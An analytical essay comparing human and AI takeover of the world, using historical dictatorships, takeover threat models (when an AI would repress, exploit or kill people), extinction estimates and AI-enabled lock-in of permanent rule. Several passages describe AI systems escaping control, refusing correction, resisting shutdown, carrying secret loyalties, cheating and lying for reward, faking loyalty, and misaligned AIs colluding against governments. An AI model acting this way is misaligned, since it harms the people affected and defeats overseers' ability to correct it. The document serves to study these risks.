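Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that someone who used obedient AI to take over the world might well be a worse ruler than an AI that took over by itself. People who seize power are probably more narcissistic, manipulative and callous than average. They may also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be, because developers reward AI systems for kindness and honesty, while evolution often favored selfishness in humans.

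Suppose 2% of people enjoy hurting others, and they are ten times as likely as everyone else to seize power if they get the chance. They would then make up about 17% of the people who seize it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how this kind of selection could make a sadistic ruler far more likely even if most usurpers weren't sadists.

Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI. An AI that had taken over would have escaped its developers' control, so their efforts to give it good values might have failed too. He thinks they could have failed only in part, leaving an AI that refused correction but still had mostly decent aims. However, he notes that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness, and an AI trained this way might fill the future with things people don't value. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad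 than a human one, but he calls the essay a rough note.

The case for human rulers is that past dictators were cruel mostly because they were frightened, greedy or badly informed. A king who lost his throne might also be killed, and officials who feared their ruler hid famines from him until it was too late. A ruler whom nobody could threaten would not need terror. He could make everyone rich without giving up anything he would notice, and an honest AI adviser could tell him when he was wrong. On this view, most people care at least a little about others and would become milder over decades of safety, so the main danger is the small minority who enjoy cruelty.

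Davidson accepts part of this argument, since people often behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already had everything would have less to get. But the argument relies heavily on the ruler having an honest AI adviser, and he can choose an AI that flatters him or order an honest one to stop criticising him. Being safe also gives him no reason to change his mind. People often give up bad ideas because others argue with them, leave them or vote them out, and nobody could do that to him.

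Readers of the essay's forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disagreed about whether a human ruler would want other people around. One argument was that most human desires involve other people, whether to be loved by them or to see them cower, so he would at least keep them alive. The reply was that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people, and that past conquerors spared many of their subjects only because they needed them. Some readers also thought the comparison between human and AI takeover depends on how hard it is to give AI good values. If it is easy, even an AI that escaped control might keep many of those values, but if it is hard, the AI's aims could be almost anything.

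### Rulers with little to fear

No past ruler has been as secure as one with a perfectly obedient army would be, so history can't settle whether such a ruler would still repress people. It can still show whether rulers became less repressive when they faced less danger.

By 1937, Stalin had defeated every rival in the Communist Party. Over the next two years, by the secret police's own count, the Soviet state executed about 682,000 people. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin was trying to destroy anyone who might help an enemy in the war he expected. This partly supports the optimistic view that a secure ruler would have less reason to repress people, because a ruler with an invincible army would not fear invasion. But the police also kept supplying Stalin with forced confessions to plots that didn't exist, and being secure would not have calmed him unless he believed he was.

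Saparmurat Niyazov ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan from before its independence in 1991 until he died in 2006, with almost no organised opposition inside the country. He renamed January after himself and made schoolchildren study the *Ruhnama*, his book of moral and historical teachings. In 2004 he dismissed about 15,000 health workers, and the following year he reportedly ordered hospitals outside the capital to close. Some of his repression followed an alleged attempt on his life in 2002, but fear of a coup doesn't explain why he made his book part of the driving test. Niyazov seems to have wanted admiration for its own sake, and a more secure ruler could want it just as much.

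Hassanal Bolkiah, who became sultan of Brunei in 1967, comes closer to what the optimists expect. He used oil money to give his subjects free health care and charged them no income tax. Yet in 2019, with no serious threat to his power, his government brought into force a penal code that allowed death by stoning for adultery and for sex between men. After protests abroad, he said that Brunei's halt on executions would apply to the new code. He may have believed the code was good for people, and a ruler of the whole world who believed the same would face no protests from abroad.

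These are only three cases, and rulers who were safe and left people alone attract less attention. Still, the three cases show that a ruler may impose a doctrine because he believes in it or enjoys it, even when it does nothing for his safety. Removing threats to the ruler would probably reduce killing more than it would reduce indoctrination.

### Advice for someone who has taken over

*So you've taken over the world* offers advice to a fictional head of an AI project who has gained control of the world and wants to do the right thing. It warns that people who fear him will tell him what he wants to hear, and that AI that excels at strategy may be much less reliable on moral questions. It also calls him a single point of failure, because a stroke that drove him mad could ruin the future for everyone.

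On his first day, he should therefore choose a council of people he admires, write it a short constitution and arrange for it to take charge within a month unless he changes the plan. In the first week, he should reduce violent conflict and speed up medical research. In the first month, he should guarantee important rights to people and organisations, start planning a better government and tell the world honestly what has happened. Within a year, he should give everyone access to superhuman AI advice. Throughout, he should avoid permanent commitments wherever he can and leave people a way to reverse his mistakes.

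He should also make some people so secure that he could not destroy them even if he became angry, because only they could safely tell him the truth. This is probably the most useful advice in the essay, and it would be the hardest to follow. In selectorate terms, he would be choosing to raise W above one. By Meng, Paine and Powell's standard, the council would need real control over some of the machines, so that it could stop him if he changed his mind.

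According to the essay, giving up power too quickly could lead to terrible mistakes, but every day a ruler keeps it does further harm. The risk of mistakes gives even a sincere ruler an excuse to keep delaying. A ruler like Niyazov would have no interest in the essay's advice.

### When an AI would need people or fear them

An AI ruler could have more varied motives than a human one. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives two reasons an AI might want power over humans: to use their labour, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival.

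Bales separates three kinds of harm. Domination means the AI has illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means people can no longer get what they need to build good lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. An AI that left the Earth to humans and took the rest of the galaxy would disenfranchise them without incapacitating them.

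An AI could also become powerful without causing any of these harms, for example by inventing a better way to mine metals. To want control over people, it would have to be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to need or fear them. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone and is unsure whether any AI would ever be in it. An AI might need people without fearing them, or fear them without needing them, which gives four cases. The table shows what an AI with large ambitions and no concern for people would have reason to do:

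| | Humans can still harm it | Humans can't harm it |
|---|---|---|
| **It needs human labour** | Repression and indoctrination, but also bargaining | Forced or paid labour, with repression to keep people working |
| **It doesn't need human labour** | Disarmament and surveillance, or mass killing | Neglect, with killing as a side effect |

An AI that needed people and feared them would be in much the same position as an occupying army. It would want informants, selective punishment and schools that taught children to accept it. Killing huge numbers of people would deprive it of workers and give the survivors a reason to fight. Bales points out that trade might serve it better than force, since people under attack could retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems. People would face the most deliberate repression in this case, but they would also have the most bargaining power.

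If the AI needed workers but they couldn't harm it, it would use repression to make them work. In the Congo Free State, King Leopold II's agents took hostages and burned villages to make people collect rubber, and very many people died. The agents needed these people's labour but still treated them badly, because they could measure how much rubber a man brought in and replace him if he died. Skilled workers would probably fare better, because careful work is harder to force, so the AI might pay them or try to win their loyalty through indoctrination.

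An AI that feared people but didn't need them would have the strongest reason to kill them. Germany's war against the Herero, in what is now Namibia, shows how little protection people have when an army sees them only as a threat. In October 1904, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found in the colony and to drive away the women and children. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed destroying the Herero, partly because the colony needed their labour. The government in Berlin cancelled the order in December, and the army put survivors in camps, where thousands died doing forced labour. Their usefulness as workers gave them very little protection, though more than they had under Trotha's order.

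An AI in that position might not have to kill anyone. Bales suggests it could keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. It might also decide that it was safer to leave humans alone if they had weapons that could survive a first attack. Indoctrination through schools would probably be too slow to help it.

Once an AI neither needed nor feared people, it would have no practical reason to spy on, teach or punish them. They might be freer to speak than people in most dictatorships. But nothing would stop the AI from taking the land, energy and materials they depended on. Bales thinks this danger depends on how broad the AI's goals are. An AI with a limited task might take very little, while one that always wanted more might take everything.

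An AI could also move from one case to another. If it built enough robots to replace human workers before it was safe from attack, it would pass through the stage in which it had the strongest reason to kill people. If it became safe from attack first, it might instead use people as forced labourers until it had enough robots to replace them. The same would be true of a human ruler who cared nothing for other people and was still building his machines.

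### Would an AI takeover kill most people?

The dispute over human survival is mostly about AI that no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still destroy them, along with all other sentient life from Earth. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, in a line that Bales quotes, that human bodies are made of atoms an AI could use for something else.

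Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that a truly indifferent AI with total power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, since its factories might, for example, boil the oceans. But the essay estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore spare them. It might also spare them because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so.

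Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Industrial growth accounts for about 15 percentage points of this. Most of the rest comes from AI killing people to win or keep power, or because it wants them dead. If humanity survived, about 35% of people would still die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

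The average combines cases in which everyone dies with others in which few people do, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity dying is the most likely outcome. Outcomes in between may also be unstable. People who saw factories making the planet uninhabitable would fight back if they could, which would give an AI that had been ignoring them a reason to kill them.

The most important number in the estimate is the 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. One reader of the essay put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and most of that came from the possibility of trade with aliens. He thought that if developers had given it real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. That seems too strong, because an AI could care somewhat about people and still think it would run the world better than they do, as many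 human usurpers have.

An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to save them. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations rarely get around to their smallest priorities, and AI systems might not either. Several AI systems racing one another to expand might be unable to risk even a short delay. An AI could also care about people in a distorted way and alter their brains so that they all approved of it. Redwood Research counts such changes as deaths if they turn people into someone very different without their consent.

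A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls their thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard it is to give AI good values, whether a badly aligned AI would win, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. This is a fair criticism of their certainty about extinction, but it gives little comfort, since even Redwood Research's more optimistic estimate would mean about four billion deaths.

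### Where the ruler's values decide

As long as a ruler needs or fears people, we can predict a lot about how he will behave without knowing much about his character. Kind and cruel rulers both want to know about plots, and a greedy AI and a charitable one would both want to avoid being switched off before achieving their goals. Their values would still affect how much they hurt people to get what they wanted, and an AI with modest goals might not resist being switched off at all.

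Almost every prediction about a ruler who neither needs nor fears anyone depends on an assumption about the ruler's values. Extinction through industrial growth requires an AI that wants a great deal and cares almost nothing for people. A human ruler might become milder, but only if he cares about others at least slightly and is willing to hear that he is wrong. A ruler would neglect people only if he were indifferent to them, and would indoctrinate them only if he cared what they believed even though their beliefs couldn't hurt him.

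A human ruler would be more likely than an indifferent AI to go on indoctrinating people once he was safe, because humans often want others to admire them or share their faith. An AI could acquire a similar interest from its training, which is full of human approval. People living under either ruler would have no way to stop the indoctrination.

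## How such rule has ended, and whether AI could make it permanent

At the end of 1969, Francisco Franco told Spaniards that he had left the future "tied up, and well tied up". He had chosen Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, and the prince had sworn to uphold the principles of the regime. Franco died in November 1975. The next year, Juan Carlos appointed a reforming prime minister, and Franco's own parliament voted for free elections. By the end of 1978, Spain had a democratic constitution.

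Franco had to leave his orders with people, who could ignore them once he was dead. Several writers think AI would let a ruler's orders outlast him. They call the result lock-in, meaning that nobody inside or outside a regime can change it or its values any longer.

### How dictators have fallen

Insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data, far more than uprisings or foreign powers did. A regime often survives the loss of its leader. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten.

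Erica Chenoweth, also a political scientist, counts mass campaigns instead of leaders. Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* covers more than 600 attempts since 1900 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 51% of the completed non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But the success rate of non-violent campaigns fell from about 65% in the 1990s to under 34% after 2010, and the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%.

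Chenoweth attributes much of the fall to the campaigns themselves. The average non-violent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Newer movements also rely more on street demonstrations, which people can organise quickly online, and less on strikes. Governments have also got better at dividing and outlasting their opponents. Most of this happened before governments had much AI, so AI can't be the main cause.

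A regime can be hard to overthrow and still be far from permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 4% chance of falling in any year, made up of 2% from insiders, 1% from revolt, and 0.5% each from war and a failed succession. If h is the yearly chance of falling, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t:

| What can still bring it down | Yearly chance of falling | Average life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
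|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, revolt, war, succession | 4% | 25 years | Practically zero |
| Revolt, war, succession | 2% | 50 years | 1 in 600 million |
| War, succession | 1% | 100 years | 1 in 23,000 |
| Succession | 0.5% | 200 years | 0.7% |
| Only rare accidents | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |

These yearly risks are invented, and real ones change as a regime ages. But a ruler who wanted to keep power for a thousand years would have to reduce every risk of losing it to almost zero.

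### War with rivals

In October 1978, Idi Amin sent Ugandan troops into Tanzania. Tanzanian forces and Ugandan exiles drove them back and took Kampala the following April. Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan also lost wars against countries they had attacked.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI might prevent rival states from ending a regime. A state with far better AI than its rivals could conquer them, or threaten them until they gave up control of critical systems. It could then monitor everyone else's technology and attack anyone who started to catch up.

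Nuclear weapons are an obstacle, since a country that is losing a war could still destroy its enemy's cities. In a November 2026 podcast episode, Forethought (2026) considered whether American dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. SpaceX might give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, would put interceptors in orbit. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, attack them with lasers from the ground, or strike the launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expected the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

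Nobody has a commanding lead in AI so far. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of one another. That gap could matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, points out that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them, and thinks the same logic may apply to AI. This is a single precedent, but it suggests that a world with several AI powers would be harder to conquer.

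Even if rival powers stop any ruler from taking over the world, a dictator could still keep permanent control of his own country. In one 80,000 Hours scenario, the government of a large country buys, copies or steals the technology it needs to entrench itself at home. North Korea has survived since 1948 beside much richer and stronger neighbours, and its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous.

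### Revolt

In the summer of 2024, students in Bangladesh began protesting against a quota system for government jobs. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and the protests turned into a campaign against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. She fled to India on 5 August, after the army decided not to fire on crowds that defied a curfew.

Rulers need other people's help, and large campaigns usually win by persuading those people to withdraw it. Dean warns in *These Parchment Barriers*, a post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, that states may soon be able to use force without soldiers and raise revenue from data centres instead of wages.

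If that happened, there would be nobody left to win over, and Chenoweth's findings would no longer apply. They would still apply while a regime was only partly automated, and that stage could last a long time. Opponents could also use AI then to plan and spread information, as 80,000 Hours points out.

Even in a fully automated economy, people might still have the power to sabotage data centres, which need electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Sabotage takes far fewer people than a strike, but it gives a ruler a reason to keep everyone away from the machines, and a surveillance system would be built to detect small groups of saboteurs. Full automation would probably do more to prevent revolt than any of the other three ways such rule has ended.

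### Betrayal by insiders

A ruler with obedient machines could dismiss the generals and party bosses who have removed most dictators, though perhaps not the engineers, as Gunitsky argues. But plotters would then need fewer people too. Instead of convincing thousands of soldiers that they are going to win, as in an ordinary coup, they would only have to take over the channel through which the ruler gives orders. Because the machines need some way to identify the ruler, an insider who stole his passwords or convincingly imitated him might take control of the whole army within hours.

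The secret loyalties that Forethought describes could also work against a dictator. An engineer or foreign spy could plant one in an AI system during training and wait years before using it. The dictator could reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve important orders, but he would then depend on those people.

Such a coup would probably not free anyone, because the new ruler would take over a working system of surveillance and force. The coup would matter more if the plotters then fell out with each other or wanted to give up the power they had taken.

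### Death and succession

Several dictators have tried to extend their lives. 80,000 Hours reports that Kim Il-sung funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on similar research, which reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that most regimes survive a dictator's death. But to last a thousand years under rulers who each reigned for 25 years, a regime would have to get through 40 successions. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all would be about 1.5%. Even a regime that survives may abandon what its founder cared about.

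AI could remove these handovers. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI system control of the army, the surveillance network and the state's computers, then orders it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. But he would have to hand over control while he was alive, and rulers have often avoided naming an heir because an heir with his own supporters becomes a rival. An AI that controlled the army would be a much stronger rival, so the ruler would have to be certain of its loyalty first.

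### The argument for permanence

The economist Bryan Caplan set out an early version of the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He observed that subjects rarely overthrew the most repressive regimes of the twentieth century. Germany lost a war, and in the Soviet Union and China new leaders chose to relax control after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan therefore thought a totalitarian regime was most vulnerable when it changed leaders and when people could compare it with freer and richer countries.

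A world government would remove that comparison, and Caplan worried that people might create one to deal with global dangers such as climate change. Better surveillance, longer lives for leaders, and control over people's genes might then help it last. He was writing well before today's AI, and his argument assumed that people would still run the regime.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work of human experts in essentially every field. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. No human would have to live that long or pass the values on.

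They claim only that this would be feasible if several conditions were met. Developers would need to be able to make AGI reliably pursue the goals they gave it. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. Lock-in therefore wouldn't require a dictator, or even bad values. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose their influence almost irreversibly without anyone planning it.

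MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus more on how soon people might have to make such decisions. They argue that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, so that societies would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. They argue that aligning AI would not guarantee a good outcome, because whoever controlled the aligned AI might use it to take over. They also doubt that people can leave all these decisions to later and wiser AI systems, because somebody may already have used weaker ones to settle who is in charge.

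### Copies, error correction and snapshots

Franco's followers each had their own idea of what he wanted. But an AI's goals depend on its written instructions and its weights (the numbers developers adjust during training), and a computer can copy both exactly.

Storage does wear out, but engineers already know how to deal with this. In the simplest form of error correction, a ruler keeps several copies of a file and regularly compares them. If the copies disagree about a bit (a single 0 or 1), the computer accepts the majority's version and repairs the rest. Suppose each copy of a bit has a chance p of going wrong in a year. With n copies, where n is odd and p is small, the chance that most of them are wrong is roughly:

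C(n, k) × p^k, where k = (n + 1)/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. If storage is so unreliable that p is 1 in 1,000, three copies reduce the yearly risk for each bit to about 3 in a million, and fifteen copies reduce it to about 6 in 10^21.

A file of a trillion bits, checked every year for a million years, has 10^18 opportunities for an error. With fifteen copies, the chance that any bit changes in that time is about 0.6%. The ruler would also need to replace old hardware, which 80,000 Hours suggests he could order the AI to do.

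The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. The comparison would not catch a saboteur who changed all fifteen in the same way, or a bug in the comparison program itself. The ruler could store copies in different places and have several checking programs written separately, but he would have to trust the people who wrote those programs.

Preserving a file is easier than preserving the behaviour of a system that learns. An AI that spent ten years governing a province might come to sympathise with its people, as a human governor might. To guard against this, the ruler could keep a snapshot of the AI from a time when he trusted it. He could regularly ask the snapshot and the working copies the same questions, shut down any copy whose answers differed from the snapshot's, and replace it with a new copy of the snapshot. A dictator who suspects a human general has to replace him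 with somebody else, who may be no more loyal.

The fresh copy would know nothing about the past ten years. It would have to learn from records that earlier copies had kept, which might contain the experiences that changed those copies. Updating the snapshot would solve this but could preserve the changes the ruler was trying to remove.

The ruler's wishes might also not cover a new situation. An order to protect the traditional family would be hard to apply to people who lived for a thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss storing a detailed simulation of a human mind that the AI could consult about such questions. Nobody can yet make such a simulation, and a simulated ruler might change his mind.

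### What could still break the system

All this assumes that the ruler's AI had the right goals from the start. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no proposed fix is reliable yet. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

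A dictator would have the same problem. If he trained his machines by rewarding displays of loyalty, they might learn to display loyalty without being loyal. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* reports a similar warning from Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks China may be dangerously overconfident that it can control the technology.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a dictator could make his own rule permanent, but a much weaker one to the idea that some regime could become permanent, because error correction preserves a mistaken goal as reliably as an intended one. If his AI turned on him, people could end up living under a lasting regime that no human had chosen.

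A ruler who gets what he wants may change his mind. As long as he can change the AI's goals, he hasn't locked anything in, and his successor might use the same power to undo his work. To give up that power, he would have to be sure he'd never regret it, and many rulers would probably keep putting off the decision. But if a ruler died before deciding, his machines might go on following his latest orders, so lock-in could happen even if he never chose it.

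If several people took power together, each might own loyal AI systems and fear that the others would betray him. Boix and Svolik point out that agreements to share power lack an independent authority to enforce them. AI might supply one. The partners could jointly build a system to enforce their agreement and let each partner's experts inspect it. This would work only if the inspections could detect a hidden loyalty, which Forethought thinks may be very hard.

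Disputes among the AI systems might not help people either. Cotra warns that if the American and Chinese armed forces both came to depend on badly misaligned AI, the two sets of systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. They would then still have to divide what they had won. People might regain some influence if one side needed their help, but a war between powerful AI systems could also kill them.

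### How likely is permanent rule?

The available probabilities refer to different events:

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan | The same, if only one country remains | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | A ruler or group entrenches its rule, over roughly the next century | 0.3% |
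| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend | 23% |

Caplan's figures depend mostly on whether rival countries survive. He thinks lasting totalitarianism would be 250 times as likely under a single world state as in a world with at least as many countries as there were when he wrote.

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed:

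0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

The last number is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If the attempt had a 50% chance of success, the total would be about 3%.

The estimate by nonplus, which Forethought's newsletter published in November 2026, is much higher. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

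Part of the gap arises because nonplus's 23% assumes both superintelligence and reliable control. If there were only a 50% chance of both, the 23% would contribute about 12% to the overall risk. But even if 80,000 Hours assumed that entrenchment was possible, its figure would rise only to about 1.25%. Some of the remaining gap arises because the two estimates cover different events. Twenty people who controlled the future might treat everyone well or later give up their power, and 80,000 Hours would not count either outcome as stable totalitarianism. Its later profile, *Extreme power concentration*, ranks the broader danger of concentrated power among the world's most pressing problems.

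All these numbers are judgements. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of human extinction do not come from any validated model or method. The criticism applies at least as well to estimates of permanent rule, which has never happened, so forecasters have no past cases on which to base a rate. The sources are also connected. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Finnveden co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, so agreement between their estimates would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

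Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, but checking Caplan's 5% estimate could take two thousand years. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that partly avoids this difficulty for other AI disasters by also forecasting smaller, observable ones, such as the loss of a thousand lives. Researchers could do the same for permanent rule by forecasting early steps toward it, such as the first police force whose machines make arrests without an officer's approval, or the first government that lets one person change the orders of an entire automated army.
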